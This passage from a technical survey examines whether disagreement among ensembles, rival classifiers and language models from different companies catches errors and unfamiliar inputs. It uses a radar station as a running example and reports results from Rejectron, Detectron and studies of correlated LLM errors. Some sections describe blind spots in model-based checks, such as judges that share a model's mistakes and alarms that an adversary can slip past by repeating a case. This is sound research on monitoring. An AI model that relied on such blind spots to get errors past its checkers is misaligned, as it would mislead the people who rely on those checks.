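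These studies mostly measured accuracy, or how well disagreement tracks error. An advantage on those measures may carry over to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Testing this would mean running mixed and identical ensembles on the same unfamiliar inputs and comparing their false alarms at the same detection rate.

### Checking the input directly

Disagreement is an indirect sign of unfamiliarity. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that an ensemble does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs, so its usefulness for detecting unfamiliar inputs needs checking in each application. A novelty detector makes that comparison. At the station, it might measure how far a track's speed and height are from those of any recorded track. If the records contained nothing like a slow armed drone, the detector would flag one even if all three modules agreed that it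 was harmless. It would also flag many odd but harmless tracks that every module judged correctly.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation where a trained program lands a small spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then disturbed further flights in nine ways, such as adding noise to the sensors, delaying the readings or jamming an engine control. The table shows results for six of the detectors, averaged over the nine disturbances. The ranking score is the chance that a disturbed moment gets a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives false alarms at a threshold that catches 95% of disturbed moments.

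| What the detector measures | Ranking score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the predicted and the actual next state | 0.874 | 37.8% |
| Unusual patterns over recent moments | 0.839 | 38.4% |
| Rarity of the current state in normal flights | 0.730 | 60.9% |
| Disagreement among several predictive models | 0.720 | 64.2% |
| Error when a network compresses and rebuilds the data | 0.705 | 66.8% |
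| Distance from the average normal state | 0.649 | 74.3% |

Disagreement came fourth, close to two of the methods that compare the input with normal data and ahead of a third. Its false alarm rate varied widely around the average, from 6% to 94% depending on the disturbance, and a random score would do about as well as the worst of these. The experiment used one simple simulation, and Mittag and colleagues meant it to demonstrate their test method, not to settle which detector is best.

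The top-ranked detector also uses an ensemble, but it doesn't measure whether the members agree. It compares their predictions with what the spacecraft does next and raises its score only if even the closest prediction is far off. It can therefore detect an error that all the members share. In this experiment it was slow because its designers used a cautious rule to set the threshold. It took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, compared with 132 for disagreement and 49 for the pattern detector. The station could run a similar check by having its physics model predict where each object will be at the next radar sweep. That would catch an object that moves unexpectedly, but not one that flies as predicted and is a threat for some other reason.

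## Can models be trained to disagree where their data gives no guidance?

They can, at least in part. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble may all agree on a case even when their training data don't determine the answer. Researchers can instead search for a classifier that matches a module on its training data but gives different answers on new cases. If one exists, the training data didn't determine those answers. Most of these methods need a batch of new cases, and they can raise false alarms when the module is right about cases unlike any it was trained on.

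### The consensus rule

A small committee can agree on a case that its data leaves open. In the guessing game, where 0.3 was too low and 0.5 too high, the four learners' guesses ran from 0.33 to 0.47. All four would therefore call 0.32 too low, and they would be wrong if the secret number were 0.31.

The consensus rule gives an answer only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. In the game, any secret between 0.3 and 0.5 fits, so the rule answers "too low" for guesses up to 0.3 and "too high" for guesses from 0.5, and abstains in between. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that this rule never gives a wrong answer, and that no other rule with the same guarantee can answer more cases.

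The guarantee holds because the true rule, if it is among the candidates, fits the training data, so whenever all the fitting candidates agree, they agree with the truth. It fails if the true rule isn't among them, as when the teacher's answers flip back to "too low" above 0.8. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the approach to problems where no candidate is perfect, and aims to do as well as the best candidate on the cases answered. The exact method generally takes too much computation, so the paper uses an approximation.

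The rule's drawback is that it leaves some cases unanswered. In the game, after *m* random examples, the undecided gap contains about 2/*m* of all cases, which is 2% after 100 examples and 0.2% after 1,000. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that abstentions also shrink in proportion to 1/*m* whenever the number of candidates is finite.

With infinitely many candidates, the rule may have to abstain on everything. Suppose the station plots each track as a point and separates threats from harmless objects with a straight line. If all the recorded tracks are harmless and lie on a circle, a line can separate any new point on the circle from the recorded ones. For each new track on the circle, then, one candidate classifies it as a threat and another as harmless, so the rule abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the rule abstains much less with straight-line classifiers when the data form a mixture of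 bell-shaped clusters.

When the candidates are straight lines, the station can apply the rule without listing them. It adds the new track to its records as a threat and checks whether a line can still separate the threats from the harmless tracks, then repeats the check with the new track labelled harmless. If a line exists in both cases, the station abstains. Later methods also give new cases a different label and check whether a model can fit it. But a large neural network can fit almost any label for almost any new case, so under a strict consensus rule it would abstain on almost every one.

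### Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, reduce the abstentions by considering only rivals that differ from the module on many new cases at once. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes *n* labelled training cases and a batch of *n* new cases without labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled cases.
2. Search for a rival that matches the classifier on every training case and differs from it on as many of the remaining new cases as possible.
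3. If the rival differs on more than a set share ε of the batch, reject all the cases on which the two differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use the original classifier to answer the cases that remain.

With ε at 5%, each round rejects more than 5% of the batch, so the search ends within 20 rounds. Each round trains a rival in the ordinary way on an altered data set, which contains every training case *n* + 1 times with the classifier's own label and every remaining new case once with the opposite label. An error on one training case therefore counts for more than all *n* new cases together, so the best rival agrees with the classifier on every training case.

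To see why this limits errors, suppose Rejectron stopped while the classifier was still wrong on more than ε of the batch. The true rule would then be a rival, because it matches the classifier on the training cases, where the classifier made no mistakes, and differs from it on more than ε of the batch. The search would have found this rival or a stronger one, so Rejectron couldn't have stopped. Like the consensus rule, this argument assumes that the true rule is among the candidates.

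Rejectron also rarely rejects ordinary cases. Every rival agrees with the classifier on all the training cases, so with enough training cases, the rivals can disagree with it on only a few new cases of the same kind.

With high probability, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on ordinary cases add up to order √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidates are by the largest number of cases they can label in every possible way. For the guessing game, *d* is 1, because a dividing line can give one number either label but can't make the lower of two numbers "too high" and the higher "too low". For straight lines in a plane, *d* is 3.

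If *d* is 10 and *n* is 10,000, √(*d*/*n*) is about 3%. When new cases resemble the training cases, standard theory gives an error rate of order *d*/*n*, which is 0.1% here. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order of √(*d*/*n*) for every problem. Their full formula includes logarithmic factors, and with the same *d* and *n* it allows up to 17% errors and 17% rejections of ordinary cases. Bringing both down to 2% takes about a million training cases.

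The guarantee holds for any batch, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar cases Rejectron rejects, so a batch of only balloons might get no answers. The guarantee also weakens if even the best candidate makes errors. If that candidate is wrong on 2% of cases, no method can guarantee that both kinds of failure stay below 5%.

### Why Rejectron needs a batch and a fixed rule

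If an alarm judges each case separately, an adversary who finds one wrong answer that it lets through can repeat that case to produce as many errors as they like. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so the repetition is noticeable only when many cases are examined together.

Suppose all of the station's 1,000 recorded tracks are harmless, and the candidates are rules that call a track a threat if its speed falls within some range. A narrow enough range fits between any two recorded speeds, so the consensus rule would abstain on almost every new track. Given 1,000 new tracks and an ε of 2%, Rejectron rejects the tracks between two neighbouring recorded speeds only if there are more than 20 of them. Ordinary traffic averages about one new track per gap, so a gap is very unlikely to contain more than 20. If thirty drones flew at nearly the same speed, their tracks could all fall in one gap,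 and Rejectron would reject them.

The researchers tested the value of examining a whole batch together, using a classifier that had learned eight lower-case handwritten letters. Half of one test batch was capitals, and half of another was near-copies of letters the classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a method that assesses each letter separately, rejected mostly capitals in the first batch but accepted the misread copies in the second. A simplified relative of Rejectron did well on both. It trained one model to distinguish the new batch from the training data and rejected whatever was clearly new, so the test is better evidence for the value of a batch than for the value of searching for rivals.

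Rejectron has to wait for a batch, so it can't help an officer with a single live track. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest uses where a late warning is still useful, such as checking an image filter's decisions daily or discovering a new disease in last month's lung scans.

Rejectron also assumes that the correct label for a given case stays the same. If a neighbouring country turns hostile, flights that officers rightly labelled harmless last year may now be threats. A rival that classifies them as threats contradicts the old labels, so the search rules it out and the station gets no warning.

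### Ensembles that disagree only on new classes

A neural network can memorise wrong labels for ordinary cases as well as unfamiliar ones, so networks trained too long to disagree would disagree on both. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, prevent this by stopping the training early.

One method starts with several copies of a trained classifier and a batch of new, unlabeled cases. Each copy trains further on the original data plus the batch, with every case in the batch given the same arbitrary label. The label differs between copies, so at the radar station one copy might learn that every new track is an airliner and another that every new track is a fighter. A real airliner labeled "fighter" conflicts with many similar tracks in the original data, so a copy learns that label slowly. The original data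 has no balloons to conflict with a balloon's label, so a copy learns that label quickly.

Training stops when accuracy on a separate set of ordinary cases starts to fall. By then the copies should still agree about airliners but give different labels to balloons. Țifrea and colleagues prove that this works for a simple network on neatly clustered data, and they found the same pattern in experiments with larger networks.

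The main tests split the classes of a standard image collection in half, using one half for training and treating the other as new. The table shows false alarms at a threshold that catches 95% of the new images. The middle column is for a model trained to distinguish the batch from the training data, much like the shortcut in the letter experiment.

| Image collection | Ordinary ensemble | Batch against training data | Trained to disagree |
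|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 31% | 60% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61% | 57% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 87% | 59% |

Training for disagreement gave the fewest false alarms on all three collections, even though it used three networks and the ordinary ensemble used five. Its false-alarm rates are still high for a station with a small review budget. On medical images that included diseases absent from the training data, the method had an average ranking score of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method.

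In these tests, half of each batch was new. The method also worked when the new share was smaller, but Țifrea and colleagues don't recommend it for very rare outliers or for real-time use. The method could help a station that had received dozens of balloons over a month, but a single balloon would give the networks little to learn from.

### Disagreement without unfamiliar examples

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) reward networks for disagreeing about hard training images, those that the ensemble as a whole tends to get wrong. The method therefore needs no batch of new cases. To save computation, they apply the reward to one random pair of networks at a time and train only the last two layers of each.

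Their disagreement score takes the highest probability any network gives to each label and adds these up. If five confident networks agree, the total is about 1, and if they give five different labels, it is about 5. The table compares ranking scores for this measure and for the confidence of the averaged prediction on photographs of objects outside the training categories.

| Five networks with | Averaged confidence | Disagreement |
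|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.911 | 0.589 |
| Different training settings | 0.923 | 0.889 |
| Training to disagree | 0.915 | 0.941 |

Disagreement between networks that differed only in their random starts was little better than guessing as a warning of unfamiliar situations. Only two layers differed, so this is a harsher test than one with fully separate networks. Training the networks to disagree made disagreement the best-scoring measure in the table, but it scored only slightly higher than averaged confidence, and a single network's confidence already scored 0.909.

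The extra disagreement also made the networks worse at labelling ordinary images. The ensemble that was best at detecting new kinds of objects labelled 82.9% of these correctly, compared with 85.4% for a single network. The ensemble that was best at detecting blur, noise and similar damage labelled only 1.0% correctly. Its five networks gave five different answers to nearly every ordinary image, so an alarm that sounded whenever two labels differed would have flagged nearly all of them. It could still detect damaged images because its disagreement score was somewhat higher for them (4.46 for badly damaged images, 3.98 for ordinary ones).

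A station could use such an ensemble only as an alarm and leave classification to another module. But the station would have to choose an ensemble before knowing what sort of unfamiliar input to expect, and the published results come from a different ensemble for each sort.

### Testing a whole batch

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron to test whether a batch as a whole has changed in a way that could make a classifier unreliable. Its method, Detectron, trains up to five additional classifiers. Each is trained to match the training labels and to disagree with the original classifier on the new cases where the earlier additional classifiers agreed with it.

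Some rivals will differ even on ordinary cases, because they can memorise those cases. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on ordinary batches of the same size, typically 100 times. It flags the new batch if rivals differ on a larger share of it than they did in 95% of those trials. This should limit false alarms on unchanged data to about 5%. A second version compares the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

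Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, on tissue slides from several hospitals, and on heart-disease records from several countries. The table shows how often each method detected the change.

| Data and batch size | Ordinary ensemble's disagreement | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% |
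| Photographs, 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides, 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides, 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart records, 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart records, 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% |

The tissue result is the most striking because ten slides were nearly always enough. Detectron's advantage on the heart records may come partly from the type of model, because it used decision trees there while the ordinary ensemble used small neural networks.

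An alarm from Detectron would indicate that this week's traffic differs from the station's records, but not reliably which tracks need attention. The individual disagreements do offer a clue, because in the photograph tests the classifier was more accurate on images where no rival disagreed with it than on the others. Detectron also has to train new models for each batch, and if the training runs too long, the rivals disagree on everything in both the new and the ordinary batches.

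### False alarms on harmless changes

A rival model shows that the training data allow another answer, but the module's answer may still be right. Suppose airliners start to fly higher than any in the station's records, and the classifier labels them harmless. A rival that labels every very high object a threat fits the old records equally well, so the two disagree and the alarm sounds even though the classifier is right.

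*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and tests Detectron on health-survey data with many artificial shifts, only some of which harmed the classifier's accuracy. With batches of 2,000 or more, Detectron detected at least 96% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. A test that raised an alarm for every shift would have about the same share of false alarms if 40% of the shifts were harmful, so Detectron may have been responding to any kind of change.

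Their own method trains a second model to predict which cases the first will get badly wrong, and raises an alarm when the share of such cases rises. Only 2% to 4% of its alarms were false, but it detected 40% of the harmful shifts with 2,000 cases and 74% with about 8,600. It also needs labelled examples of the classifier's past errors, and the second model could also be wrong about unfamiliar cases.

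Harmless shifts don't explain all of Detectron's false alarms in this comparison. It also raised an alarm for 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases that contained no shift, when its threshold should have allowed about 85. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the threshold was set, so the 60% may overstate the problem. The objection doesn't depend on that figure, because Rejectron's guarantee limits rejections of ordinary cases but not of unfamiliar cases that the classifier gets right.

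The high-flying airliners would be a correct detection for an alarm meant to catch unfamiliar inputs, but Detectron is meant to catch errors.

### A flaw in the training objectives

A failed search for rivals can also reassure people wrongly. If the true rule is among the candidates and no rival differs much from the module on the new cases, the module can't be making many errors there. But a failed search shows that no rival differs much only if it would have found the one that differs most.

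Networks learn by small adjustments, so researchers can't train them directly on a count of disagreements, which changes in jumps. They use a smooth loss instead. In December 2025, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that two common substitutes, including Detectron's, are inconsistent when there are more than two labels. Even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, minimizing the loss may not maximize disagreement.

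For example, suppose there are five labels and a certain kind of track is twice as common in the new batch as in the training data. If the objective gives both data sets equal weight, a rival gains more by differing on these tracks than it loses. But Detectron's loss rewards spreading probability evenly over the four alternative labels, so the loss is lowest when the rival gives the module's label a probability of 1/3 and each alternative 1/6. The module's label is still the most probable, so the rival agrees with the module.

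The proposed repair penalises only the probability *p* of the module's label, through the loss −log(1 − *p*). The best value of *p* in the example is still 1/3, but the rival can now put the other 2/3 on a single alternative, and so disagree, without increasing the loss. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that the repaired objective is consistent for any number of labels. The example contradicts this, because spreading the probability evenly gives the same loss as concentrating it, so training could still end with the even spread.

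In tests on 130 combinations of models and changed image data, the new loss found more disagreement than one of the older losses almost 80% of the time. Marchant and colleagues also ran Detectron on the heart records with five levels of disease. The new loss raised its ranking score, which measures how well it tells changed batches from unchanged ones, from 0.821 to 0.908 with batches of ten patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with batches of 20. Detectron's original heart-disease results used only two labels, for which the old and new losses are equivalent, so the flaw didn't affect them. However, a stronger search doesn't reduce false alarms on harmless changes, because it finds more rivals there too.

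## Do language models from different companies catch one another's errors?

Using language models from several companies is an easy way to get redundant modules built by different people. These models catch some of one another's errors but share many others, and the more accurate two models are, the more often their remaining errors coincide.

### Shared wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their evidence comes from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HELM (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

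When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies, other things equal. But two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company had a larger effect than accuracy, raising agreement by about seven points, compared with five for the same difference in accuracy and eight for a shared architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found,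 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

These figures describe the errors that models still make. Better models make fewer errors in total, so two models can share fewer errors even as the proportion they share rises. This is compatible with the earlier finding that shared error shrinks as language models get larger.

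Language models from different companies can make the same errors. On HELM, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 exam questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option and were marked wrong, but in six of these the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional. As models improve, though, these questions should make up a growing share of the apparent errors, so they may explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found.

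A more recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found almost no benefit from mixing companies among the strongest models. It tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers, and measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. Leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges within Google's Gemini family. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight one, which anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, so many of the extra disagreements would be false alarms on cases the leading judge got right.

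### Why lower correlation may not help much

Even when models from different companies have less correlated errors, they may share nearly as many. Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

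How often two models both accept a false claim depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them when the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both error rates fall to 15%, the figure drops to 6.8%. A more accurate pair can therefore wrongly agree on fewer false claims than a pair whose errors are less correlated.

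With one of the two types of probe, pairing models from different developers lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement was slightly higher for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for pairs from the same developer (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a station would learn far more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who made the models.

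### When every model fails

A station could add more models, but they may all fail on some questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions without answer options, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%. Because there were so few of these questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

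To make the prediction, Chen gave each model a hidden score on each question and counted the model as wrong when its score fell below a threshold. The scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, and Chen set the correlations between them to match how often each pair of models failed together. Chen then simulated 400,000 questions and counted those that every model got wrong.

No such calculation can be reliable for three or more models, because pairwise figures don't determine how often all of them fail. The table shows two ways three models could perform on 100 questions.

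| Models wrong | Failures clustered | Failures scattered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 64 |
| Exactly one | 36 | 12 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 24 |
| All three | 8 | 0 |

In both columns, each model is wrong on 20 questions, each pair is wrong together on eight, and every pair has an error correlation of 0.25. But all three models are wrong together on eight questions in one column and on none in the other, a difference that can't be seen by looking only at pairs.

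If these are yes-or-no questions, the number of alarms doesn't help tell the two cases apart either, since the models disagree on 36 questions in both columns. Clustered failures leave eight silent errors, compared with none when the failures are scattered. A majority vote, however, does better with clustered failures. It gives eight wrong answers, compared with 24 when the failures are scattered, which is worse than a single model. A set of models that is good for voting may therefore be bad for an alarm.

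Chen attributes the high all-wrong rate to a few questions that are hard for every model. These questions resemble the common causes in the beta-factor method. Suppose all models fail on 5% of questions and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. Two models then fail together on 8.8% of questions, three on 5.8%, and ten on 5.0%. In Chen's data, a simpler version of the prediction was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67, as expected if such questions exist.

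Some of the 17 questions may have been graded wrongly. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for this benchmark in 2026, and the grading program could have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. A question with a wrong answer key would also count as a failure of all 67 models. However, the actual rate also exceeded the prediction on programming problems, where Chen judged answers by running the code. On five of the 63 problems, all 18 models failed.

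Whether every model misses a question also depends on the question's form. Among 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had a panel of five models grade the written answers, there were ten (12.7%) that every model got wrong. With four options, some model is likely to pick the right one even if none can work it out. If 52 models each guessed at random, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in three million.

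### All wrong is not the same as all in agreement

An alarm based on disagreement between models misses an error when all the models give the same wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, this happens whenever every model is wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four language models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 questions (5.7%), and a disagreement alarm could not have caught any of these errors.

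With more answer options, models can all be wrong without giving the same answer. In Bradley's data, all 37 models were wrong on 160 questions, but they all chose the same wrong option on only one. An alarm that sounded at any difference would have flagged the other 159. Chen's 17 mathematics questions also allowed many different wrong answers, so the rate at which all models were wrong limits how often a vote can be right, but not how often an alarm can detect an error. A person who sees the disagreement can also supply an answer that none of the models gave.

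*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. Unequal skill is probably another reason. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, so the vote did much better than a typical member, but it counted the weakest model's answers (0.577) as much as the strongest's. Chen found the same pattern among 15 models. Across all groups of three, a majority vote scored on average ten points lower than the group's best member on a hard set of questions. But among models of similar quality, a vote of three different models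 beat a vote of three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

An alarm triggered by any disagreement would look better than the vote on the Colombian questions, but it would create a lot of work for reviewers. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. On the other 205, some were right and some wrong, so the alarm would have flagged at least those. Gemini made about 29 errors, of which at most five could have gone unflagged, so the alarm would have caught at least 24, or 83%. But reviewers would have had to check two thirds of all the questions, and only about one flag in eight would have pointed to an error by Gemini.

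Using fewer models would produce fewer flags, but the choice of models would matter more. The strongest models tended to give the same answers as one another, even when they came from different companies. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same company as Opus.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges, treating their answers as the key for grading other models. Whenever a judge and the model it graded made the same mistake, this method counted the mistake as correct. On HELM, each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself.

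### A second model's surprise

An ordinary disagreement alarm needs an answer from every module. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper method in which the second model doesn't have to write anything. It processes the question together with the first model's answer, and its output shows how probable it would have considered each piece of that answer. If the answer has *T* pieces, with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*_T, the second model's surprise is

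surprise = exp(−(log *q*₁ + … + log *q*_T)/*T*).

Gorbett and Jana call this cross-model perplexity. Suppose the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (the correct year is 1941). If the second model gives the answer's two pieces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If it gives each piece a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 1.1. A high value suggests an error, even if the first model was nearly certain of its answer.

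AUROC, the ranking score from the spacecraft test, is here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The models were small, with 270 million to 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the leading models, whose errors seem to overlap more.

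Gorbett and Jana also compared surprise with two signals that take more computation. One is whether the two models give different answers, and the other is how much ten answers from the first model differ in meaning. The table shows average ranking scores for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate.

| Task | Second model's surprise | Different answers | Inconsistency of the first model |
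|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Trivia, with a text to consult | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trivia, from memory | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Plain disagreement did at least as well as surprise on every task, and much better on arithmetic. Surprise is mainly attractive when there are too many cases for the second model to answer itself.

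The 0.90 for arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because in one of the pairs the first model got 24% of the problems right and the second got 90%. When two such models disagree, the second is usually right, so a station that can run the second model on every case should use its answers.

Checking also worked well between some evenly matched models. On MMLU, when one 7-billion-weight model checked another from a different developer, surprise had a ranking score of 0.90, while the entropy of the model being checked was at chance. But when the same checker checked another model of about that size on trivia questions with a text to consult, surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute failures like this to the two models having the same gaps in their knowledge. In all their pairs, the checker was at least as accurate as the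 model it checked, so they didn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

### Disagreement between models and within one

Asking one model the same question several times can also catch errors when its answers vary, but not when it repeats the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

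Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, added other models to catch such errors. They first measure how much one model's answers differ in meaning from each other. They then measure how much further those answers are from the answers of other models, and add the two:

total uncertainty = inconsistency within the model + extra disagreement with other models.

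For example, suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the answers of other models. The inconsistency is 0.05, the extra disagreement is 0.55, and the total is 0.60. By definition, the total equals one minus the average similarity between models, so it is an ordinary measure of disagreement, calculated from several answers per model instead of one.

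Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks, including trivia, translation and summaries. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers in each method, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The total gave a better average ranking score than inconsistency alone on every task, with gains of up to 0.15. On a set of difficult factual questions, it raised the score from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much older than today's leading models.

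Other models were most useful when the first model was most consistent. Among the 5% of answers on which the first model was most consistent, wrong answers disagreed with other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. An alarm that consulted a second model only when the first was inconsistent would miss these errors. A second model with less than half as many weights as the first still improved the ranking somewhat, so a checker doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it checks.

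The extra disagreement was a poor signal by itself. On seven of the ten tasks, it was worse than inconsistency for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. It worked worst on summarization, where two models can write different summaries that are both good.

In practice, the gains were modest. If a person takes the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, the model's accuracy on the rest depends on how uncertainty is measured. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, accuracy was 66.2% with inconsistency alone and 69.2% with the total. On questions about common misconceptions, using the total lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%. Another language model graded the answers, so any mistake it shared with the tested models would have been marked correct.

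### Choosing models that differ

If company names are a poor guide to diversity, a designer could compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for 38 models from 20 providers. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar two models' answers were with a program that compresses text. If *C* is a text's size after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

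distance = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *xy* is the two texts joined together. Suppose two answers compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together. The distance is 500/1,200, or 0.42. If they had no patterns in common, the joined text would take about 2,200 bytes and the distance would be 1.

The answers' length and mix of letters also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of each answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a designer could use it before having any labelled cases.

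Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks tested, after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Pairs that differed more in meaning, but not in structure, did not share fewer errors.

Tieman and Markou then considered every group of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models gave the same answer.

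The benefit for an alarm is less clear. Suppose the alarm sends a question to a human reviewer unless at least four of the five models agree. The diverse groups would then have sent reviewers more questions, but their answers to the rest were right no more often than those of other groups. There is weak evidence that all five models were wrong at once less often in the diverse groups, by about 0.4 questions per 100. When all five were wrong, they also seemed less likely to give the same answer, but that difference could be due to chance.

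Language models from different companies offer only limited diversity. Tieman and Markou found that the 38 models' answers were similar in meaning, and they suspect that the companies' training data and methods have converged. Some companies may also train their models on the outputs of other companies' models.

### Errors on benchmarks and unfamiliar questions

All these studies measure whether disagreement reveals errors on benchmarks, but they largely do not test whether it reveals unfamiliar situations. Testing that would require mixing ordinary and unfamiliar inputs, as researchers did with image classifiers.

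Three questions in the Colombian benchmark happened to require information that the models probably lacked. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues believe came too late for the models' training data, and only one of the 15 models got it right. The other two concerned a government resolution that the models weren't given. One model answered the first correctly, and none answered the second. An alarm that compared all 15 models would have sounded for the two questions that one model got right. At a station with only two or three models, all of them could easily have agreed, especially since models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

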